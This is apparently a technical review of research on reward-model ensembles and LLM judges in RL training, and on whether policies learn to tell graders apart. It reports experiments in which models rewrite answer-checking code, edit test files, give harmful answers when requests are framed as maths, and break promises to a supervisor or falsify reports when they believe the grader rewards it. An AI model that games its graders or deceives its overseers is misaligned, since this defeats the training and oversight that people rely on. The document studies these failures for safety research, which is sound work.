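That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the new judge is harder to exploit. Only one of the original 16 runs went wrong. If the true failure rate was 1 in 16, another 16 runs with the old judge would have a 36% chance of all being clean, and it would take 47 runs to bring that chance below 5%. Su also uses the new judge for both training and evaluation, so an exploit would raise both scores. A reference-matching check like the one that exposed the original problem would be more informative.

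The other runs are weak evidence that mixing graders helps. Eight of them used the same judge for 40–45% of their prompts and other graders for the rest, and none exploited the judge. But three of the four models that trained on the judge's scores alone didn't exploit it either, so a single failure is too little evidence to conclude that the two groups differ.

A new judge can also share the old one's weaknesses. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) propose checks for judges that score whether outputs are safe. After a version update, developers should rescore a fixed set of human-labelled outputs to confirm that the judge's confident verdicts are still accurate enough. They should also repeat a training run to see whether the policy produces more harmful outputs that the judge misses. A completely different judge needs full validation, including a human audit.

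Lee and colleagues applied the first of these checks to a commercial judge. The old version confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses, and the new version passed 29. Two other safety classifiers missed 15 and 16 of the original 30, compared with about three expected if the errors were independent. Alternating between the old judge and either classifier would therefore catch some of these responses part of the time, but both graders would still miss about half of them at every step.

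## Does scoring with several graders at once give a better policy?

Training on several graders' combined scores has usually produced a better policy than training on a typical single grader, but not always better than training on the best one. Combining scores helps most when the graders make different mistakes, because no way of combining them removes a mistake that all the graders share. The graders in this section are all meant to measure the same quality, so the purpose of combining their scores is to cancel errors, not to balance different goals.

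### Ways to combine scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining the scores $r_1, \dots, r_K$ that $K$ graders give an output:

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k r_k, \qquad \min_k r_k, \qquad \bar r - \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_k (r_k - \bar r)^2$$

The mean works well if the graders' errors are independent and as often too high as too low. But if one of five graders overrates an output by 10 points and the others are accurate, the mean is 2 points too high, and the policy can exploit that. The minimum is too high only if every grader overrates the output, but one grader's mistake can give a good output a low score. The third rule subtracts a penalty for disagreement, which assumes that graders disagree mainly when some of them are wrong.

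Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, add two rules for language-model judges that rate outputs from 1 to 5. The first weights each judge by its confidence. It uses the probabilities that the judge assigns to the five possible ratings to calculate an average rating $E_k$ and a variance $V_k$, and the reward is

$$\frac{1}{5}\cdot\frac{\sum_k c_k E_k}{\sum_k c_k}, \qquad c_k = \frac{1}{1+V_k}$$

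A judge that puts all its probability on a score of 4 gets a weight of 1. A judge that splits its probability equally between 1 and 5 has an average of 3 and a variance of 4, so its weight is only 0.2. Their weighted average is 3.83 before the division by 5, compared with a plain mean of 3.5. The weighting assumes that judges are less confident when they are wrong.

The second rule drops disputed outputs. If the gap between the highest and lowest ratings exceeds a share $\tau$ of the scale's range, the output gets the mean reward of the undisputed outputs in its group. Its advantage is then zero, so the policy learns neither to write it nor to avoid it. This rule uses agreement as evidence that the graders are right.

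In the following example, three graders score four outputs from 0 to 10. The penalty uses $\lambda = 0.5$, and the last column uses $\tau = 0.3$.

| Output | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus penalty | Dropped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decent | 6, 6, 7 | 6.3 | 6 | 6.2 | No |
| Bad, fools one grader | 10, 5, 5 | 6.7 | 5 | 3.9 | Yes |
| Excellent, one grader misjudges it | 9, 9, 2 | 6.7 | 2 | 1.2 | Yes |
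| Bad, fools all three | 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | No |

The mean ranks the output that fools one grader above the decent one. The cautious rules put these two in the right order, but the minimum and the penalty also rank the excellent output last. None of the rules detects the output that fools every grader.

Taking the minimum score also acts like a disagreement penalty that grows as developers add graders. If the graders' errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the lowest of two scores averages 0.56 standard deviations below the mean, the lowest of five 1.16 and the lowest of ten 1.54.

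Taking the minimum also requires the scores to be on a common scale, and those from reward models trained on comparisons aren't. If one model scores two outputs 10 and 12 and another scores them 3 and 1, both minimums come from the second model, so the first has no influence. Eisenstein and colleagues fixed this by adding a term to reward-model training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. Taking the mean doesn't require this fix under GRPO, which already removes constant offsets between models' scores.

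### Ensembles of reward models

Coste and colleagues tested their three rules in a simulation where a reward model with 7 billion parameters, instead of human raters, labelled pairs of responses. They then trained five much smaller reward models on those labels, changing only the random seed. In some experiments they flipped 25% of the labels to match how often human raters disagree.

They first used the ensembles to pick the best of up to 12,500 responses. The large model scored the final choice about 30% higher than the average result from a single small model when the labels were correct, and up to about 75% higher when labels were flipped. But with flipped labels, choosing by the mean score eventually led to worse responses as the number of candidates grew, while using the minimum or the disagreement penalty did not.

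In PPO training, the two cautious rules reduced reward hacking but ended it only when combined with a small KL penalty (weight 0.01). A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to end it, which noticeably lowered the final score. Going from three to four reward models helped, but adding a fifth made little difference.

This set-up favours ensembles because the large model's scores were the standard for quality, so quirks in those scores could never show up as reward hacking. Human labels, by contrast, contain systematic errors that every reward model trained on them can learn.

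Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels and found smaller benefits. They compared single reward models with two kinds of five-model ensemble. In the first kind, the models differed only in the seed for the final training on preferences. In the second, they also differed in the seed for pretraining. When each was used to pick the best of 64 summaries, a larger reward model scored the pick higher than the starting policy's summary 85.3% of the time for a single model, 87.3% for the first kind of ensemble and 90% for the second. Averaging the five scores usually worked as well, or nearly as well, as the more cautious rules for combining them.

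During reinforcement learning, ensembles whose members had different pretraining were also the least prone to reward hacking, but they still allowed it. Lists made up about 8% of the assistant's answers in the human preference data, but roughly 50% after training, both for the ensemble and for three of its five members. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries instead became shorter and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models disagree about outputs near the boundary between good and bad, but can make the same wrong guess about outputs unlike anything in their training data, so disagreement can be low even when the reward is wrong.

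Running five large reward models takes a lot of compute, so later work shared most of the network between them. Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, gave one network three final layers and used the lowest of their three scores. A larger reward model scored the resulting policy about as highly as a policy trained with three separate reward models.

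Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, also gave each ensemble member an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that modifies the shared network. If there are $K$ members, and the network has $M$ parameters, each final layer $\ell$ and each adapter $a$, then separate models need $K(M+\ell)$ parameters, shared ones need $M+K\ell$, and shared ones with adapters need $M+K\ell+Ka$. Adapters raised the score on a conversation benchmark from 4.20 to 4.35, but the uncertainty in each score was about 0.1. Using the mean of the members' scores and using a version with a penalty for disagreement gave similar results.

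*UMM-RM* (2025) describes two further options: averaging the parameters of several reward models, and routing prompts to specialised parts of one model. Sharing parameters saves computing power but loses the benefit of different pretraining, which Eisenstein and colleagues found makes an ensemble more useful.

### Two judges with the same rubrics

Liu and colleagues applied the approach to rubric judges. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Base for 100 steps on medical or scientific questions, each with its own rubric. Five judges used the same rubrics, so differences between policies trained on a single judge came from the judge or from chance. They then trained policies on pairs of judges. Their method, RaRE, combines two rules, confidence weighting and dropping.

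GPT-4o mini scored the medical policies on 3,931 English prompts from HealthBench. It had also been a training judge, so a model from another family, GLM-5.3-Flash, regraded some of the policies' answers.

| Training judges and rule | GPT-4o mini's score | GLM-5.3-Flash's score |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 0.257 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 | 0.285 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.309 | 0.290 |
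| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.322 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 | 0.332 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.339 | 0.308 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, mean | 0.307 | – |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, mean and dropping | 0.347 | 0.322 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, confidence weighting | 0.330 | – |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, confidence weighting and dropping | 0.364 | 0.355 |

The choice of a single judge changed the result by 4.3 points (on a 100-point scale), more than the 3.9 points the policy gained from training with Gemini. Training on the plain mean of Gemini's and DeepSeek's scores gave a result between those from training with each judge alone, so a developer would have done better with DeepSeek alone. Using both new rules with DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini gave the best policy under both graders, and that policy led on all seven HealthBench themes. It also beat the 0.335 scored by a policy trained with GPT-4o, and its judge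 calls cost about a quarter as much ($4.46 compared with $18.42).

The rise from 0.307 to 0.364 overstates what the new rules add, because the judges also changed. Gemini doesn't provide the probabilities that confidence weighting needs. With the same judges, dropping disputed outputs added 4.0 points for one pair of judges and 3.4 for the other. But GLM-5.3-Flash scored the policy trained on Gemini and DeepSeek, with disputed outputs dropped, about a point lower than the policy trained on DeepSeek alone. And when GPT-4o mini supplied the reward and DeepSeek only helped decide which outputs to drop, the score rose by just 0.3 points.

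Results also varied unevenly with the threshold for dropping. Liu and colleagues tested Gemini and DeepSeek on 1,000 HealthBench prompts. They tested DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini (with confidence weighting) on half of the benchmark.

| Threshold $\tau$ | Outputs dropped, Gemini and DeepSeek | Score, Gemini and DeepSeek | Score, DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dropping | 0% | 0.314 | 0.331 |
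| 0.35 | 2% | 0.273 | 0.337 |
| 0.30 | 5% | 0.330 | 0.365 |
| 0.25 | 9% | 0.301 | 0.235 |
| 0.15 | 14% | 0.251 | – |

The researchers conclude that a threshold of 0.30 removes the outputs on which judges fundamentally disagree, while stricter thresholds remove too much of the training signal. That doesn't explain why dropping 2% of outputs lowered the score by four points in the first pair while dropping 5% raised it by 1.6. Variation between training runs is a likelier reason. The HealthBench confidence intervals come from resampling prompts, so they don't include that variation. The 1,000-prompt test also cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, which would penalise any run whose answers happened to grow long.

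For the second pair, the team checked the chosen threshold on the other half of HealthBench, where it scored 0.362. This guards against a threshold that suits one set of prompts by luck, but the same trained policy answered both halves, so the result could still come from a lucky training run.

Confidence weighting was similarly sensitive to details. On the 1,000 prompts, weighting each judge by the probability of its most likely rating, instead of by its variance, lowered the score from 0.336 to 0.214, below the untrained model's 0.266. The two weightings should often produce similar rewards, so the large gap may again partly reflect unstable training.

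On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the team trained each policy with five seeds. Policies trained with a single judge scored 34.5% to 40.6%, and those trained with RaRE scored 41.2%. The gain over the best single judge isn't statistically significant, and is less than one question on a test of about 99. When the team averaged over ten orderings of the answer choices on all 198 questions, RaRE scored 39.3% and the best single judges 38.4%, a difference that is also within the margin of error.

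Liu and colleagues warn that dropping disputed outputs could remove cases where one judge correctly flags a safety problem that the other misses. One of their examples shows how this could happen. The policy was asked whether doctors may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother, and the rubric required it to say they should not. It answered that overriding the refusal could be justified, which GPT-4o mini rated 4.99 out of 5 and a newer DeepSeek model rated 1.96.

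The strict judge was right, but dropping the output means the policy gets no penalty for it. Confidence weighting wouldn't help much either, because an average of 4.99 is possible only if GPT-4o mini was almost certain of a 5.

Such cases may be common. In four runs with these two judges, the rule dropped about a quarter of 25,600 outputs, and GPT-4o mini had rated 99.6% of the dropped outputs higher than the other judge had. Much of the disagreement that the rule treats as uncertainty may therefore come from one judge being more lenient. Subtracting each judge's average rating first, as in the earlier discussion of scales, would show how much disagreement remains.

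### Why shared errors limit every rule

A simple model separates the errors that combining can remove from those it can't. Let $q(y)$ be an output's true quality, $s(y)$ an error that all the graders share and $e_k(y)$ an error particular to grader $k$:

$$r_k(y) = q(y) + s(y) + e_k(y)$$

Averaging over many graders removes $e_k$ and leaves $q + s$. The minimum, the disagreement penalty and the dropping rule don't remove $s$ either, because they depend on differences between graders and $s$ is the same for all of them. The policy can still raise its reward by finding outputs with a large $s$, as it did with lists and long summaries in the experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues.

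Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much judges' errors overlap. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer for each of 1,000 items was the majority verdict of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation $\rho$ of 0.39. The number of independent judges whose average error would vary equally is

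$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

However many similar judges a developer adds, this number can't exceed $1/\rho$, or about 2.6. Five judges already provide nearly 2.0.

The nine judges' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. In a simulation of independent judges, the majority vote was right about 94% of the time. On two similar datasets and a set of preference pairs, the real judges' majority vote was 2.5 to 6.5 points less accurate than the best judge. More complex voting methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the real and simulated votes, apart from one unstable method that closed 21% on one dataset but did worse than a plain vote on another.

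Unanimous answers weren't reliably correct either. All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and 9% of those answers were wrong. A rule that drops disputed outputs would keep all of these wrong answers.

Some of the overlap may reflect ambiguous items, on which people disagreed too. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people gave the same answer, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones. A developer needs correct answers to identify the best single judge, so a panel can still be a sensible choice when correct answers aren't available.

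Choosing more varied judges helps to some extent. The ten small judges tested by Hossain and colleagues were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, while six frontier models were equivalent to only 1.9. Adding five of the small judges to the six frontier models raised this to 3.8, and the accuracy of the majority vote on 400 preference pairs rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. But weak judges add errors as well as independence, and a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3% accuracy despite being equivalent to just 1.4 independent judges.

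Hossain and colleagues tried two ways of deciding which majority verdicts to trust, and how well each worked depended on the pattern of the judges' errors. Discounting agreement among judges with correlated errors helped when most judges failed on the same items. When the failures came from a smaller group, counting only the support from judges outside that group worked better.

One proposal is to use a small set of trusted labels to choose between rules for combining graders' verdicts. On eight factuality datasets, this procedure picked plain majority voting every time. Gupta and Joshi note that the methods for correlated judges in their survey had not been tested in reinforcement learning, where training pushes the policy toward mistakes that score highly.

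### Pessimistic reward models and too much caution

An ensemble considers only the few reward models that developers happened to train. The pessimistic reward model of Xu and colleagues instead searches for an unfavourable model among those that fit the human comparisons:

$$\min_r\; \big[V_r(\pi_r) - V_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big] + w\,L(r)$$

Here $V_r(\pi)$ is the average score that reward model $r$ gives a policy, and $\pi_r$ is the policy that samples several outputs and keeps the one $r$ scores highest. $L(r)$ measures how badly $r$ predicts the human comparisons, and $w$ is the weight on $L(r)$. If $w$ is too small, the reward model can score the reference policy's outputs highest, and nothing pushes the new policy to improve on them. If $w$ is very large, the result is an ordinary reward model.

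Xu and colleagues used PPO to train a 1-billion-parameter policy to summarise texts with each type of reward model. The table shows how often a judge preferred the policy's summaries to human-written ones.

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

The pessimistic model prevented the collapse that occurred when the policy trained on ordinary scores without a KL penalty. Combining the pessimistic model with a KL penalty gave a worse policy than using either one alone, because the penalty kept the policy close to the reference model and ruled out good summaries that the pessimistic model could already score safely. On summarization, the best pessimistic result was only 0.6 points above the ordinary reward model with a KL penalty. The gap was larger for writing positive film reviews, where the pessimistic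 model scored 98.3 out of 100 and the ordinary model with a KL penalty scored 91.8.

Pessimism doesn't remove systematic errors in the labels themselves, because even the most pessimistic reward model still has to predict those labels well.

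## Can a policy learn which grader is scoring it?

A policy can learn to behave differently for different graders if something in the prompt predicts which one will score the output. The cue could be the topic, the format or the system message (standing instructions placed before the user's request). Some experiments have produced policies whose behavior depends on such a cue, and others show that some models act on what they believe graders reward. Neither set of experiments shows a policy working out from its rewards which of several graders was scoring it.

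A policy can learn to use an unreliable cue. Suppose that, in the running example, a system message points to the right grader only 80% of the time. With a KL weight of 1, the optimal policy writes the confident wrong answer W 60% of the time under B's message, compared with 87% if the cue is always right and 14% if there is no cue. Under A's message, it writes W 1.6% of the time. A's low scores for W no longer reduce W much under B's message, because A rarely scores those outputs.

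### Behaviour, beliefs and motives

A policy that behaves differently under different graders may only have learned to be terse about mathematics and friendly in chat, with no internal representation of who or what is scoring it. Researchers have to question the policy about graders or examine its internal activity to show that it holds beliefs about them. To show that those beliefs cause its behaviour, they also have to change a belief, keep the prompt the same and see whether the behaviour changes.

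### Different scores for different prompts

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, made the scoring depend on the prompt's format. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, on chat messages and harmful or borderline requests. Each request appeared twice, once in plain words and once as a mathematics problem. A judge rewarded full, helpful answers to everything except harmful requests in plain words, for which it penalized compliance. The same harmful request was therefore scored by two contradictory standards, but the format always indicated which one applied.

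The policy learned to satisfy both graders. On harmful requests that were not in the training data, the share of seriously harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps for the mathematical versions but barely rose for the plain versions.

Part of this split existed before training, when the model answered 8% of the mathematical versions and none of the plain ones. The penalty could matter only if compliance began to spread to plain requests, so the experiment doesn't show how much the penalty contributed. Harmful answers also became somewhat more common when requests were rewritten as code, but hardly more common when they were rewritten as scenes in a story. The model could have learned all of this without any belief about graders, and its reasoning after training often seemed to treat a harmful request as a standard optimisation problem.

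Khursheed and colleagues also trained versions of the model to follow written rules, which included avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. This slowed the rise in harmful answers but didn't prevent it. In some runs, a second judge scored answers to some of the other prompts for obedience to the rules. The models still gave harmful answers to 65% of the mathematical versions after 120 steps.

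Another of their experiments is closer to the schedules that assign graders by dataset. They trained the rule-following models on programming tasks whose tests could be cheated. In some runs, about a quarter of each training step went to conversational questions about the rules, and a judge scored the answers. Some of these questions were about not gaming a metric, but adding the conversational questions didn't reduce cheating on new programming tasks. The policy may have learned one standard for conversation and another for code. Alternatively, lessons from short conversations may not carry over to long programming tasks, or a quarter of the training may have been too little.

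### When a habit spreads beyond its prompt

Behaviour can also come to depend on the prompt even when the grader never changes. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles together with the code that checked the answers. The model had to return both its solution and the checking code, so it could earn full reward by rewriting the check to accept anything. The researchers first trained the models on about 15,600 examples written by another model, 1.2% of which cheated, and then used reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then cheated on 96% of puzzles.

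In another version, every training prompt described the loophole. This technique, called inoculation prompting, is meant to tie an unwanted behavior to a prompt that users will never write. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B cheated on nearly 100% of puzzles when the description was present and on almost none once the researchers removed it. The description is close to an instruction to cheat, so instruction-following explains some of the difference. It can't explain why Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated so rarely without the description, since the same model cheated almost every time when the description was left out of training.

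In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a much weaker split. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a grader that accepted any program whose own tests ran without an error, even if those tests checked nothing. Ordinary training used a system message called "Programmer", while inoculation used one that encouraged hacking. The original model never hacked, and the table shows how often each trained model did under four system messages.

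| Training | Programmer | No system message | Helpful | Hacking forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 49.8% | 41.8% | 54.7% | 53.6% |
| Inoculation prompting | 42.7% | 23.3% | 45.1% | 39.1% |

After ordinary training, the model hacked as often under a message that forbade hacking as under the training message. Inoculation only partly reduced hacking, and its results varied widely between runs. Zhao and colleagues also cite a case from OpenAI, which had rewarded metaphors about creatures under a "nerdy" persona prompt. The habit spread to other personas, and the chatbot began mentioning goblins where they didn't belong.

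To test when a trained habit spreads beyond the system message it was learned under, the team trained 120 models to imitate examples of four behaviours, including flattery and reward hacking, under 15 different system messages. Before training, they measured how far each message moved the model's internal activations from their state with no system message. Habits stayed more closely tied to messages that moved the activations further, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. If this carries over to reinforcement learning, a lenient grader is more likely to affect the policy on all prompts when the prompts it scores keep the model's activations close to their default state.

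In most of these runs, nothing discouraged the habit under other messages, but a second grader might discourage it. Zhao and colleagues tested something similar by penalising any change in the model's behaviour when there was no system message. Without the penalty, a Qwen3-4B model trained to imitate hacking under a generic assistant message hacked about 69% of the time under that message and 70% under others. With the penalty, the figures were 74% and 11%. The penalty therefore made hacking depend largely on the message, which training under the generic message alone had not done. In reinforcement learning, a similar penalty kept hacking at or below 0.2% under every message, including the training one, perhaps because the policy must find an exploit before the grader can reward it.

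### Implanting beliefs about a grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models act on their beliefs about graders. They changed the beliefs and kept the prompts the same:

1. They generated thousands of articles, memos and other documents about an invented world. In one set, OpenAI's automatic code grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build lists in Python) and users prefer ordinary loops. In the other set, the preferences are swapped.
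2. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on each set. The documents describe what graders and users prefer, and never show a model acting on it.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks, with no mention of anyone's preferences, and counted how often each copy used comprehensions.

If $R$ is the share of programs that use comprehensions, the measure is

$$\text{gap} = R(\text{grader wants them, users don't}) - R(\text{users want them, grader doesn't})$$

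A positive gap means the model favors the grader's preference over the second party's. The second party is needed because a model that learned only the grader's preference might treat it as the users' preference too.

The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They compared the grader with users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law, and also tested two other style choices. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the gap in the grader's favour over each of the three grew from the first checkpoint to the last. The gaps between those three changed much less. The growth was uneven, and the evidence for it was mixed on two of the four original task sets.

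The researchers then implanted beliefs about honesty. In the test, a model needs special access to finish a programming task. To get that access, the model must promise a supervisor never to use a particular editing tool, but it can finish the task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often the model broke it.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
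|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time before the documents, so nearly all the change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, also showed a much larger effect at the late checkpoint.

When Højmark and colleagues asked directly about the implanted coding preferences, every checkpoint almost always recalled the grader's preference correctly. The early checkpoint therefore held the belief too, but the belief influenced its behavior less.

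Training that rewards hacking had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models that had learned to edit test files to earn reward. With that training, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The implanted documents didn't mention test files, so the models had learned something more general than editing them.

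### Rival explanations

Later checkpoints also thought about the documents more often, which could explain the growing gap. On ten of the task sets, among the 20% of outputs with the longest reasoning, the share that mentioned an implanted preference rose from about 1% to 11%. The gap still grew when the researchers kept only outputs that recalled the preferences correctly. But that left at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's outputs on each of those ten sets, and outputs in which a model brings up graders unprompted may not be typical.

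A model may also associate code more closely with graders than with users or executives. Højmark and colleagues suggest checking this by setting the grader against Python's official style guide, but they had not run that test. The evidence of growth during training comes from a single run of one model.

Ordinary prompt sensitivity is a more serious problem for experiments that state the grader's preference in the prompt. The same team put such a statement in the user's message to GPT-5.5. In two comparisons, the results favoured the grader's preference by 19 and 40 points. Adding a one-line label that hinted at a subtle bug reversed both gaps, to 9 and 5 points against that preference. A model may respond to such a statement because it suspects a test, so a change in behaviour after a mention of graders is weak evidence of a stable motive.

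The implanted-belief study avoids that problem, but it varied what models believed about a grader rather than the grader that trained them. It shows that beliefs about graders can influence a policy's behaviour, but not that switching graders would teach a policy to recognise each one.

Højmark and colleagues cite evidence from Anthropic that comes closer to showing that a policy can learn which grader is scoring it. Claude Fable 5's internal activity differed between training environments that were easier to exploit and those that were harder, and the difference grew during training. Suppressing the activity associated with graders changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward. Policies can apparently pick up natural cues about how they will be scored, although recognising a weak grading set-up is not the same as recognising a particular grader.

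### Traits that pass through a judge's scores

A judge can also influence a policy that has no information about who is scoring. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) used GRPO to train two small models to write lists of invented words or numbers. The judge was the policy's own starting model, prompted or fine-tuned to prefer one animal, such as elephants. It scored each list by the log-probability it assigned to that list. The lists could not contain the animals' names, and the policy never saw anything the judge wrote. For each run, Kim and Choi trained a matching policy under a judge that preferred a different animal, then compared the two policies after 80 steps.

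They planned 48 combinations of model, judge type, list type and animal pair, and excluded two because of problems with the lists. In 17 of the remaining 46, the policy's preferences moved reliably towards its judge's animal. The effect disappeared when they removed only the part of the reward that differed between the two judges. Each judge had given slightly higher scores to invented words that shared letters with its animal's name, and each animal also biased the judge towards larger or smaller numbers.

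The shifts were small. A shift of 0.035 on the researchers' scale, which is within the range they found, changes the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%. In several combinations with a reliable shift, the animal the policy named when asked hardly changed. Kim and Choi also report that undesirable traits appeared in policies' answers when judges preferred qualities such as rudeness.

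Each run had one judge, so any conclusion about a pool of judges is an inference. If judges take turns at random and the policy can't tell them apart, a trait found in one of five judges would have about a fifth of the influence on the average update that it would have if that judge were the only one. Opposite traits would tend to cancel. A trait that all the judges share would keep its full influence.

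The choice of judges may matter as much as their number. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge and the policy came from different model families, because the judge's trait raised the scores of different lists. A pool of judges from several families may therefore pass on less of any one judge's traits than a pool made by prompting the policy's own base model in different ways. Either pool protects less if the prompt reveals which judge is scoring.
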